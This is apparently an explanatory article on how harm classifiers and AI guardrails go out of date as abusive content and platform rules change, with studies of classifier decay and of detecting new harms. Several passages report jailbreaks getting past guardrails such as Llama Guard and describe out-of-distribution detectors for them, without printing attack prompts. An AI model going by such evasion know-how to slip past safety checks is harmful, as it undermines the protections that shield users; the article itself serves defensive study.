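# Keeping harm mitigation up to date as harmful content and its definition change

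## What shifts when harm shifts, and where protections sit

Harm mitigation on online platforms and in AI systems means keeping harmful material from reaching people, for example by removing abusive posts from a social network or getting a chatbot to decline a request for bomb-making instructions. Platforms receive far more material than their staff can read, so they rely for much of this work on classifiers, which are programs that label content as, for example, "abusive" or "acceptable", usually with a probability. Developers build a classifier by collecting examples, having people label them, and adjusting the program's weights (its internal numbers) until its outputs match the labels. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to refuse harmful requests in a broadly similar way, from sample answers and human ratings.

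Every such collection of examples dates from a particular time, and so do the rules its labellers followed. People then coin new insults, and platforms rewrite their policies. Drift is any change over time in the content a system sees or in the correct label for that content. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *GOODTRIEVER*, criticised academic work on toxic language for mostly assuming that toxicity doesn't change. Because it does, someone has to keep the protections current, and the right repair depends on what has changed.

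### Four kinds of change

In a content change, the rule stays the same but abuse takes new words, targets or forms. For example, when platforms banned "thinspo", a tag for posts that promote eating disorders, users wrote "th!nsp0" instead. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which users respond to a ban by creating another variant or taking over an innocent tag such as "#edsheeran", which a platform cannot block without blocking innocent posts too. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, treat such disguises as routine on social media and group them by how they hide the meaning. Targets also change, and Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Adaptable Problematic Content Detection via Continual Learning*, point to the rise of anti-Asian racism during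 the Covid-19 pandemic.

A new category is a kind of harm that nobody trained the system to recognise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists intimate deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people who never agreed to them, among the misuses of image and video generators. An older nudity filter might catch some of these images by luck, but it has no label for the missing consent that makes them harmful. Omrani and colleagues count a task as new if the model has not yet been trained on labels from it. By that test, even a long-standing harm can be new to a system, as sexism would be for a classifier trained only on labels for racism.

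In a rule change, the policy changes and so does the correct label for the same text. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "hateful conduct". The new text expressly allows allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, according to *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that users may now call gay people mentally ill on Facebook, Threads and Instagram, although Holocaust denial and blackface remain prohibited. KVIA reported that under the earlier policy Meta could have removed the comments about mental illness. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* page defines the offence as a direct attack on people over protected characteristics, including sexual orientation and gender identity. The permission is a fairly narrow exception to this broad definition, so someone who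 read only the definition would label these comments wrongly.

The remaining change is a move to a new domain, meaning another platform, language, target group or use. In *Detecting Harmful Content on Online Platforms*, Arora, Nakov and colleagues (2021) compared the published terms of 42 platforms and found large differences in what they cover. For example, all the social media platforms in the sample had rules on self-harm, while half of the health forums did not mention it explicitly. If a patients' forum adopted a classifier that a social network had built to flag talk of self-harm, the classifier would process a different mix of posts, and the forum might well have no matching rule to enforce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have also found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data.

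### Which probability moves

Two of these changes can be described with probabilities. Let x be a piece of content and y its correct label. Then p(x) is how often each kind of content appears, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct label for x. Their product is the joint distribution, p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x), and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which factor changes.

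In a content change, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, and a post tagged "th!nsp0" still promotes an eating disorder. But a classifier only estimates p(y|x), and its estimate is good where training examples were dense and close to guesswork where there were none, as with new slang. The old labels are still correct, so a team can keep its whole archive, add labelled examples of the slang, and train on both.

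When a rule changes, p(y|x) changes while p(x) can stay the same, which many authors call concept drift or concept shift. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) simulates both covariate drift and concept drift. It produces covariate drift in image data by blurring or restyling the picture and keeping the label. It produces concept drift by keeping the picture and replacing its label y with π(y), where π is a permutation of the labels.

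In this second situation, old labels make the classifier worse. Each archived comment that calls gay people mentally ill and is labelled "remove" now trains a Meta classifier to enforce a policy that Meta has abandoned, and collecting more examples from the same archive strengthens the error. Someone has to find the affected examples and relabel or discard them. Developers cannot prepare for this by making the original classifier more robust. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that no system can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between content and label, because nothing the system has learned from reflects those changes. The system has to learn again later, possibly from new labelled examples.

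*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many existing labels a rule change can make wrong. Twenty moderators sorted 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, taken from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, into four levels of risk. Safety experts then wrote four exemptions. One lowers the risk level of a factual post about a single person that does not generalise to a whole gender, and another does so for posts that only explain the law. The exemptions changed 10,000 labels, though the posts stayed the same, so a classifier that had reproduced every old label would have been wrong on one post in five. For the classifier that the researchers fine-tuned, precision averaged over the four levels fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. The experts devised this policy change for the test, and it only made the rules more lenient, so a real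 revision could easily be messier. Still, four labels in five remained correct, and much of the work after a rule change is likely to be finding the ones that did not.

New categories and new domains fit the scheme less neatly. A new category can add to the possible labels, which Lu and colleagues allow for by letting the label set vary with time. The old labels are then incomplete, because no archived example has the new label, though some may deserve it. If the existing policy already prohibited the harm in general terms, the new category resembles an extreme content change. If the platform had to write a new rule, the rule has changed as well. A move to a new domain can shift p(x), p(y|x) or both, and a team should read the new platform's policy before reusing any labels there.

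Whether a change counts as a content change or a rule change also depends on what x contains. In the "#edsheeran" example, if x is only the tag, then p(y|x) changed when eating-disorder communities took the tag over, although no platform changed its rules. "Harmless" labels that were correct for the old posts are now a poor guide to new ones. If x also includes the video and the account behind it, the old and new posts look different, and the case is an ordinary content change. Researchers' terminology adds to the confusion, because *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution. A method that a paper says handles "concept drift" may therefore have been tested only on new vocabulary.

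### Where protections sit

A content classifier runs on the platform and assesses what people post. With a language model, protections can sit in three more places. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) mainly distinguishes external safeguards, which surround the model, from internal ones, which developers train into it.

The usual external safeguard is a guardrail, a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs and outputs. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API are well-known examples. *CARE* (2025) describes guardrails as blocking prompts that break the rules and checking each finished response before the user sees it. Guardrails are attractive for keeping protections current because developers can retrain or replace them without changing the language model.

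Protection can also be trained into the model's weights. Developers train the model on examples of refusals, or train it to favour the answers that human raters prefer. They also write jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse) and train the model to resist them. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) notes that this kind of training is expensive to repeat and may lag behind new jailbreaks. Some of this lag is unavoidable because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. If a company has published the weights for anyone to download, it can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

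The last place is the step at which the model picks its next word. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each choice it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A method that works here changes the scores and leaves the weights as they are, which is why *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) presents it as a way to steer output without extensive retraining. In the system that Pozzobon and colleagues built, developers fill two stores with example text, one toxic and one non-toxic. At each step the system searches both for passages that resemble the text so far and looks at which token came next in them, with closer matches counting for more. The model's own scores z then combine with scores from the non-toxic store, z⁺, and from the toxic store, z⁻:

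p(next token) = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Softmax is the standard function that turns scores into probabilities. A token becomes less likely if it often follows similar passages in the toxic store but seldom does in the non-toxic one. The constant α sets the strength of this effect. The researchers found that a larger α reduces toxicity but makes the text less fluent.

Developers put protections in several of these places at once. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, call this strategy defence-in-depth, in which another layer may still prevent the harm if one fails. But layers also make updating harder. If developers relax a rule and update only the guardrail, the model will still refuse requests that the guardrail now lets through, because its weights haven't changed. Users will notice no difference until developers have updated both.

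### Error rates, and how a fixed classifier gets worse

The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that a system misses. Recall is the share it catches, so the two add up to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here on a scale of 0 to 100. For a language model, the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

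A classifier's recall can fall even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose it catches 90% of abuse in familiar wording and 20% of abuse in new slang, and a platform receives 1,000 abusive posts a month. If slang makes up 10% of the abuse in January and 40% by June, the classifier catches 830 abusive posts in January and 620 in June.

| | Abusive posts | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, familiar wording | 900 | 810 | 90 |
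| January, new slang | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| January, total | 1,000 | 830 | 170 |
| June, familiar wording | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| June, new slang | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| June, total | 1,000 | 620 | 380 |

Recall has dropped from 83% to 62%. The classifier performs on each kind of post exactly as it did in January, and only the mixture has changed. The amount of abuse plays no part in this: had it doubled to 2,000 posts with slang still at 10%, recall would have stayed at 83%. (A change in how common each label is, with the content under each label unchanged, goes by the name of label shift.)

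Whether anyone notices an increase in missed harm depends on which figure they watch. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful comments that are missed, from the share of all comments that are harmful and missed. If the invented platform carries 100,000 posts a month, the second figure rises from 0.17% to 0.38%, which looks small, while the false negative rate rises from 17% to 38%.

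### Fine-tuning, forgetting and replay

The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the classifier, which means training it further on new examples. Suppose the team fine-tunes it on slang alone. Recall on slang rises from 20% to 80%, but recall on familiar abuse falls from 90% to 50%. On June's mixture, the classifier now catches 300 familiar posts and 320 in slang, for the same total of 620 as before the update.

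Forgetting is this loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones. It happens because the model uses the same weights to detect old and new abuse, and training on slang alone does not penalise mistakes on the older wording. The team could train a fresh model on everything each time, but Omrani and colleagues point out that the cost of this rises with every added task. Continual learning is the attempt to train a model on a sequence of tasks or data while keeping what it learned before.

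One of its simplest methods is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data so that the model keeps its earlier behaviour. Replay suits the slang problem because the old labels are still correct, but it can teach the model outdated labels after a rule change. A Meta team that replayed its 2024 archive without relabelling it would train the classifier to remove comments that the company has allowed since January 2025.

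## Measuring how quickly a fixed system goes out of date

The classifier above that lost 21 points of recall in five months was an invented example. To measure how fast real classifiers decline, researchers train one on posts from an early period, leave it unchanged, and score it on posts from later periods. Much published work on abuse detection instead uses a random split, in which researchers shuffle the whole dataset, train on most of it (often about 80%), and test on the rest.

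### Why random splits hide decay

Suppose a dataset of posts from 2019 and 2020 is split at random into training and test sets. The training set then contains posts from nearly every week in the test set. If an insult first appeared in April 2020, the classifier has probably been trained on correctly labelled examples of it. A classifier in use does not have this advantage, because everything it screens is newer than its training data. The random split therefore estimates how well the classifier would do on more posts from 2019 and 2020, and is a poor guide to how well it would do in 2021.

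Training on posts from 2019 and testing on posts from 2020 removes the advantage. But a low score could also mean that the 2020 posts are harder for any classifier, so the test needs a comparison. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) makes one using about 256,000 comments that readers submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators checked every comment before publication and rejected about 6.5% of them, and the researchers used these decisions as labels.

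One classifier trained on comments from roughly the first year. A control classifier trained on the same number of comments, drawn at random from all twenty months, so the two differed only in the dates of their training data. Both were tested on the same comments from the last eight months, which neither had seen in training. The control reached an F1 of 63.2, and the classifier trained on the older comments reached 59.0.

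The 4.2-point difference probably understates how much old data hurts performance, because only a third of the control's training comments came from the eight test months. A classifier trained entirely on recent comments might have done better still.

### Gradual and abrupt decline in a newspaper's comments

The monthly scores include the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

| Test month | F1, control | F1, older data only | Gap |
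|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 69.3 | 65.5 | 3.8 |
| December 2019 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 5.1 |
| January 2020 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 1.0 |
| February 2020 | 63.6 | 59.3 | 4.3 |
| March 2020 | 64.2 | 52.5 | 11.7 |
| April 2020 | 61.7 | 53.2 | 8.5 |
| May 2020 | 62.4 | 53.7 | 8.7 |
| June 2020 | 57.2 | 47.3 | 9.9 |

The older classifier's F1 fell by 18 points over the eight months. Its age cannot explain all of this, because the control's F1 fell by 12. Part of the shared decline may come from how F1 was averaged. The figures must be averages over the labels "abusive" and "acceptable", because in June both classifiers' F1 was lower than both their precision and their recall, which is impossible for a single label. Such an average can change with the proportion of abusive comments, even if the classifier is as good as before. The gap between the two classifiers is a better guide to the effect of age.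 It was between 1 and about 5 points until February and between 8.5 and 12 points from March onwards.

The clearest case is March 2020, when the older classifier lost almost 7 points in a month while the control gained slightly. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in the comments from January and February and 3,019 times in those from March and April. The classifiers used counts of frequent words and word pairs, so they could learn nothing about a word missing from their training comments.

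Justen and colleagues also divided the twenty months into five four-month periods, trained a classifier on each, and tested it on all the others. F1 dropped by as much as 31 points when the test comments were later than the training comments, but little or not at all when they were earlier. The researchers suggest this is because new stories build on old ones and keep their vocabulary. If that holds elsewhere, a classifier trained on recent posts may detect old abuse better than one might expect. However, each period had only about 5,000 comments, and the labels came from moderators' routine work, so any change in their standards would also count as decay.

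In an earlier experiment on Italian tweets, Florio and colleagues found similarly steep declines. According to Justen and colleagues, they trained two classifiers on 4,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them every month from September 2018 to February 2019. Over those six months, F1 fell by 28 points for an older statistical method and by 23 points for BERT, a Google language model that learns from large amounts of unlabelled text before being trained for a particular task. The results are too old for the numbers to apply directly to a current system, but they show that BERT's initial training on general text did not protect it from going out of date.

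### How much of the decay comes from topics

Results from a single newspaper or set of tweets might be unusual. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) compared random splits with splits by time on five datasets in four languages in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. They sorted abusive and non-abusive posts by date separately, then trained on the first 70% of each and tested on the last 15%. This kept the proportion of abuse the same in training and testing, which removes one of the doubts about the German figures. The table gives F1 for BERT or the similar model RoBERTa.

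| Posts | Period covered | How the collectors found them | Random split | Split by time | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | Searches, including one for a television show | 83.26 | 66.33 | 16.93 |
| Italian tweets, hate speech | 26 months | Neutral keywords for immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 74.85 | 65.13 | 9.72 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | Random collection, then filtering with lists of hateful words | 73.44 | 72.67 | 0.77 |
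| Chinese Weibo comments, sexism | 8 years | General terms such as "feminism" | 77.52 | 76.81 | 0.71 |
| English tweets, abuse and hate | 10 days | Random sample, boosted with probable abuse | 88.49 | 87.99 | 0.50 |

Datasets that cover a longer period mostly show larger drops, but the Chinese dataset covers the longest period and shows hardly any. Elapsed time is therefore not enough to predict how much a system will decline.

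Averages over both labels also understate the damage. On the English tweets about sexism and racism, the best classifier was a RoBERTa model already trained on eleven hate-speech datasets. Its F1 fell by 12.9 points, but its recall on abusive tweets fell from 84% to 40%. Precision on those tweets rose from 83% to 88%, so someone who checked only the posts it flagged would have thought it was improving.

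Jin and colleagues attribute most of the decline to new topics. The later abusive tweets in that dataset are largely about the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules* and its contestants. The show was among the collectors' search terms, and tweets about it became common only in 2015, around when the test period begins. The classifier could not have learned that "Kat" was a contestant whom viewers disliked. It did better when a tweet about the show also contained a word such as "girls". Some of the labels are also debatable. In one tweet that the annotators counted as abusive, the writer only calls Kat a horrible person and hopes that she and her partner leave the show.

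To test their explanation, the researchers removed words tied to particular topics from the data and trained again. The drop shrank from 12.93 to 9.65 points. This is weaker support than it seems, because three quarters of the drop remained. The drop also shrank only because the random-split score fell more than F1 on the later tweets, which went from 74.7 to 72.1. A more selective removal, limited mainly to names and hashtags from the show, left F1 on the later tweets almost unchanged at 75.0. Deleting topic words seems to reduce the measured drop without making the classifier much better on new posts.

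The researchers also gave the same test tweets to OpenAssistant, a chatbot model, without training it on the dataset. It scored 7 points higher on the later tweets than on the random selection, possibly because more of the later tweets contained swear words (8.4% against 5.6%). The trained classifiers therefore did worse on the later tweets because of what they had learned from the earlier ones, not because the later tweets were harder in general.

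Collecting posts by keyword can also hide change, because the posts all share the keyword whatever else has changed. Pramanick, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises*, ran the same kind of comparison as the German study on tweets about disasters rather than abuse. One dataset covers 17 days around Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and its collectors gathered everything that affected users had posted. Training only on the earlier half of that dataset lowered F1 by 6.5 points. In two collections that relied on keywords, the average drops were 4.4 and 4.1 points. The comparison is loose, since the keyword datasets are mostly much smaller and have different labels. If the keyword refers to a passing event, as with the cooking show, the collection may exaggerate decay instead.

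Pramanick and colleagues also propose a single number for how sensitive a system is to time. Divide the data into consecutive bins, and let F(i, j) be the F1 of a model trained on bin i and tested on bin j. Then

TR = (1/N) Σ |F(i, j) − F(i, i)| / |i − j|

where the sum runs over all N pairs of different bins. Dividing by |i − j| gives a change per step, so a loss between neighbouring bins counts for more than the same loss between distant ones. The measure is convenient for comparing models, but it mixes tests on later posts with tests on earlier ones. If decay runs mainly forwards, as it did in the German comments, the average will understate what happens to a deployed system. It also counts an improvement as if it were a loss.

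A fixed classifier can get only slightly worse even when the targets of abuse change. Xin and colleagues trained a classifier on early comments from Civil Comments, a collection from news sites, and tested it on comments from 2017. The text as a whole barely shifted (a distance of 0.08, where 0 means identical), but the share of attacks on people's identity rose by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had set the classifier to catch at least 85% of toxic comments in the earlier data, and it still caught 84.5% in 2017.

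### Twenty language models on six years of posts

Large language models are trained on far more text than any abuse dataset contains, so they might go out of date more slowly. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, several small open models and moderation services such as Google's Perspective. It had the models classify English Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset as "respectful" or "toxic". It computed F1 separately for each year from 2017 to 2022, then averaged the years. The detailed results therefore show weak years that the average could hide.

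GPT-4o had the best average, 70.8, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 76.2 in 2017 to 60.3 in 2022, while its F1 on other posts stayed close to 75. Most of the models got worse on hateful posts and better on the others. The researchers suspect that models rely on older associations. For example, a model may read "gammon" as ham when the writer means it as a political insult.

This looks like decay, but the experiment differs from those above in having no early training period. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, later than every post in the test. A change in the mix of posts could also produce the pattern, and the published scores make it possible to check. One of the weakest models, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on the hateful label in every year, apparently because it called everything respectful. For such a model, recall on non-hateful posts is 100% and precision equals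 q, the share of posts that are non-hateful. Its F1 on that label is therefore

F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

The model's score rose from 67.1 in 2017 to 82.8 in 2022, which means q rose from about 50% to about 71%. Hateful posts fell from about half of the sample to less than a third.

Given q, GPT-4o's two F1 scores for a year determine its error rates. Its recall, the share of hateful posts it caught, was about 81% in both 2017 and 2022, while its false positive rate rose from roughly 31% to 36%. Its F1 fell mainly because a smaller share of posts was hateful in 2022, so false positives made up more of the posts it flagged. These figures are approximate because the calculation assumes that FLAN-T5-small gave one answer throughout and that both models answered nearly every post, but most of the best model's apparent decay still seems to be label shift.

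The second *Hatevolution* experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of new vocabulary. It uses 341 pairs of sentences that differ only in that one has a familiar word where the other has a word or sense that emerged between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling". The meaning stays the same, so the label should too. Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs. FLAN-T5-large did so in 16%, GPT-4o in 9.4% and Perspective in 2.9%. A few models never changed their label, but only because they gave every sentence the same one. Most of the new words have nothing to do with abuse, and some labels might also have changed if the replacement had been a familiar synonym. Still, the experiment shows that an unfamiliar word can change a model's label when the rest of the sentence and its meaning stay the same.

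Di Bonaventura and colleagues then tested whether static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test examples, predict these results. They ranked the models on four established hate-speech benchmarks and compared the rankings with those from the two experiments, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The four correlations were between −0.28 and −0.15 for the yearly scores and between −0.31 and 0.19 for the new words. The researchers conclude that models with high scores on static benchmarks will not necessarily do well as language changes.

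That conclusion is fair, but the results don't support the stronger claim that benchmark leaders do *worse* over time. With 20 models, all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. The fixed benchmarks' average correlation with one another, 0.36, also overstates how well they agree, because one pair reaches 0.86 and the other five average about 0.26. Time may not be the main reason for the mismatch, since four of the models had trained on data from one of the benchmarks, and posts from Singapore are a new domain for many systems, whatever their date. For a team choosing a classifier, a benchmark score is no substitute for testing on its own recent posts. The study does not estimate how quickly the benchmark score goes out of date.

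### How long coded words last

Measured lifetimes for coded terms are hard to find, and the available evidence suggests that they vary widely. An interviewer for Scientific American remarked that online words now rise and fall within days or weeks, but the remark was not based on measurement. If slang were replaced every few weeks, no classifier could stay current for long.

Many coded expressions are rare. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) found 184 of them in Chinese online reviews, of which 111 appeared only once. A few became common, but an expression that everyone recognises no longer conceals much. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) traced 672 spelling variants on Instagram to 17 hashtags about eating disorders that the platform had restricted. These counts show how many forms people can produce under pressure, but not how long each form lasted.

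Other codes persist for years. *From Welcome New Gabbers to the Pittsburgh Synagogue Shooting* (2019) tracked antisemitic terms on Gab, a social network associated with the American far right. The most common was "globalist", which can also be neutral, and its use stayed consistent over the network's whole history. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) followed dog whistles, which are phrases with a hidden meaning for insiders. Racial dog whistles in the US Congress increased from the start of the civil rights movement, with peaks in years of major welfare and tax reforms. On Reddit, anti-vaccine dog whistles peaked in 2021, after the Covid-19 vaccines arrived. In both settings, current events seem to have influenced how often people used existing codes.

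A term can also take years to catch on. In WILL's *from cool to selfie to slay*, the linguist Adam Aleksic says TikTok users write "unalive" instead of "kill" because they expect the platform to suppress videos containing "kill". He traces "unalive" to a Spider-Man meme from 2013 and a Roblox meme from 2018. Later, he says, a mental health community on TikTok adopted it and people began to use it offline. This is one expert's account of one word, but it suggests that a term can exist for at least five years before it matters to moderators.

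The best measurement of stability comes from *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* (de Kock, 2024), which covers over four million Reddit posts and comments from the "manosphere", a group of communities hostile to women, between April and December 2018. De Kock represented each word's monthly usage as a list of numbers and measured how much those numbers changed. They changed less for insider terms than for general words of similar frequency. This weakens the common assumption that in-group language changes especially fast, but only for established terms, because the data excluded words with 20 or fewer users, which removes most failed coinages. The study also covered only nine months, which is a short time.

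*HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) looked for words that acquired a hateful sense over a century or more. The researchers began with 21,263 entries from lists of offensive language and kept words with both innocent and derogatory definitions. They then had two of Google's Gemini models judge the remaining words in two roles, as a linguist of the early 20th century and as a present-day one, and a word qualified if the two judgments differed. Repeated runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of words, so the researchers pooled ten runs for each model and kept the words that both models had found. After a manual check, 19 words remained, among them "snowflake", "pansy", "ratchet" and "shill". The researchers treat it as a sign of quality that the method recovered five words they had picked in advance, but their instructions for the historical role had already named "snowflake"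 as inoffensive.

Franzese and colleagues counted 19 words in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. "Swine" appears 37,265 times in the newspapers and 237 times in the posts. The counts combine all senses of a word, so a large share of these uses presumably refer to the animal. All 19 words moved from innocent to hateful. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since newspapers rarely printed insults and many of the posts come from extremist forums. An insult that was common in speech in 1900 but absent from print would look modern in this data. The data also has a gap between 1964 and 2001, so it cannot show when any word changed or how fast.

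*HALTT* is more useful as a reminder that when a word takes on a hateful meaning, a test should include examples of both the hateful and the innocent uses. The innocent meaning usually remains in use. If developers teach a classifier that "snowflake" is an insult and then measure only recall, they won't notice that it has started to flag posts about the weather.

### How often to check

How often a team should test its system depends on what is causing the decay. Changes in vocabulary alone seem to have a limited effect on performance. Jin and colleagues measured the overlap between the words in the training and test posts. Splitting the posts by time instead of at random reduced this overlap almost twice as much in the Chinese dataset as in the Italian one, yet F1 fell by 0.7 points in Chinese and by 9.7 in Italian. The Chinese dataset was about one subject throughout, which fits the view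 that new topics matter more than new words. There were only five datasets, though, so differences in language and labelling could also explain the result. Where gradual change in wording is the main concern, a test every few months is probably enough, and four months seems a reasonable upper limit based on the German comments.

Topics change with events, which a fixed testing schedule can miss. A newspaper that tested its classifier in February 2020 and planned the next test for June would have missed the worst month-to-month fall in the data. Teams would do better to keep the regular test and add another whenever a major story starts to dominate what people post. Results on the disaster tweets suggest running this extra test within days. For foreseeable events, such as elections, teams can reserve labellers in advance.

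If the decay comes from how researchers collected the data, it is weak evidence about any live system. The 17-point drop on the English tweets is partly due to collecting tweets by searching for a cooking show. A platform therefore needs its own measurement, from a random sample of its current traffic that people label under the current rules. It should report recall and the false positive rate separately, because F1 can fall when harmful posts simply become rarer, as it did for GPT-4o.

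The cost of labelling limits how often anyone can do this. With n harmful posts in the sample and a true recall of r, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n). For a recall of 83%, the margin is about 5 points with 200 harmful posts and about 2 points with 1,000. At the German newspaper, where moderators rejected 6.5% of comments, a random sample would need about 3,100 comments to contain 200 harmful ones. On the invented platform, where 1% of posts are harmful, it would need 20,000 posts. A monthly test with 200 harmful posts could detect a collapse like the one in March 2020, but it could not distinguish a loss of one or two points a month from sampling error until several months had passed.

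## Noticing a new kind of harm in live traffic

A monthly test on a random sample is a poor way to discover a harm that nobody has named yet. If the new harm makes up one comment in 10,000, a sample of 3,100 comments, the size the German newspaper would need, has only a 27% chance of containing an example. Even if it does, the person labeling that comment may find that no label fits. Teams therefore use other signals to start an update: reports from users and customers, their own testing, detectors of unusual inputs, clusters of unfamiliar content, and checks on what a model produced.

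How well a signal works depends largely on whether the harm is a content change or a new category. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds getting past a guardrail that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs for business customers. New jailbreaks look unfamiliar, but a new category can arrive in ordinary wording that doesn't look like an attack.

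### Reports and internal testing

People can object to content that no classifier has a label for. Sangfor learns of new categories mainly from its customers, such as a bank that noticed the guardrail letting through requests for help with gambling.

However, most people who see harmful content don't report it. The Lisbon Council, a think tank, reproduces a 2026 survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which only 12% of 11- to 17-year-olds who had come across harmful content used a platform's reporting tool. Reports are probably even rarer with chatbots, because the person who receives a harmful answer has usually asked for it. Unlike the bank, the people asking for gambling help had no reason to complain.

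Platforms' own figures also show that little of their enforcement starts with an outside report. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to record each moderation decision in a public database. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) counted about 184 million actions that Facebook took on its own initiative in the second half of 2025, or 99.9% of its total. Another 186,213 followed notices of illegal content from the public, and 809 followed notices from trusted flaggers, expert organisations whose reports get priority. These counts leave out complaints that did not allege anything illegal, and some of the data is plainly unreliable. For example, Snapchat recorded 1.76 million actions after public notices in its database entries, but 2,961 in its own report.

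Reports still matter despite their small share, since most own-initiative actions presumably concern harms that the platform already knows how to find. One accurate report of something new can be more useful to a team than thousands of routine removals. But reporting takes work. Trujillo and colleagues note that users often have to judge whether content is illegal without legal training, and that trusted flaggers have limited resources. *There is literally zero funding* (2026) is an interview study of these organisations.

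Internal testing can find a weakness before outsiders exploit it. Sangfor's security staff look for new jailbreaks in their own attack exercises, research papers, security forums and customer feedback. For each jailbreak, they write a description and collect at least 30 examples. Confirming the jailbreak and preparing this evidence takes about two hours, not counting the time spent searching. But internal tests "can only test for issues we think to look for", according to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how the AI company Anthropic monitors use of its chatbot.

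### AdaptiveGuard and unusual inputs

An automatic detector can examine every prompt, including those that nobody reports. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source or population than the training data, and many jailbreaks look very different from ordinary questions. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail triggered by this difference. The researchers worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator that had developed a customer-service chatbot. In a preliminary test, Meta's Llama Guard caught 72 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. When the researchers disguised the same prompts with three jailbreak methods, it caught 50, 20 and 12.

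AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier that labels prompts "safe" or "unsafe". For each prompt x, one of its later layers produces a list of numbers f(x), a kind of summary. The researchers averaged these lists over the safe training prompts and over the unsafe ones, which gave two centres, μ_safe and μ_unsafe. The distance from a new prompt to centre c is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x, c) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

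The matrix Σ records how much each number varies in the training data and how the numbers vary together. A deviation therefore adds more to the distance in a direction where training prompts hardly differ. For example, if there were only one number and its standard deviation were 2, a prompt 6 units from the centre would be at distance 3. AdaptiveGuard takes the smaller of the two distances. If it exceeds a threshold that 99% of training prompts stay below, AdaptiveGuard flags the prompt, and only flagged prompts trigger an update.

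The detector had a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8%, for an F1 of 96.1, on 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts. It benefited from earlier training to separate ordinary prompts from 17,176 jailbreak prompts in another collection.

The precision would be far lower in live traffic. In the test, more than half of the prompts were jailbreaks. The published figures imply about 33 false alarms among the 954 ordinary prompts, a false positive rate of 3.5%. If a service received 100,000 prompts a day and 100 of them were jailbreaks, a detector with the same error rates would flag about 95 jailbreaks and 3,500 harmless prompts. Fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

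Yang and colleagues then updated a single model on the ten attack types in succession, as a company would have to do. The model learned from roughly 50 prompts of each type and was tested on 50 more. It caught all the test prompts of every type. When the researchers stopped each round of training once the model had reached 95%, it caught 98% on average, with 86% and 92% for the two hardest types. Each update took 0.6 seconds, and screening a prompt took a hundredth of a second.

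These results show that a guardrail can learn a new attack from very few examples, but they are weaker evidence that the whole loop works. The update experiments used only 992 jailbreaks that the detector had already caught, and no false alarms, so they do not show what happens when harmless prompts trigger training. The tests also did not include harmless requests written in the same unusual forms as the attacks, so the model may have learned only to block the form. The paper describes testing each attack type as the model learned it, so it is unclear how well the model still caught the first type after learning the tenth.

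### When the trigger never fires

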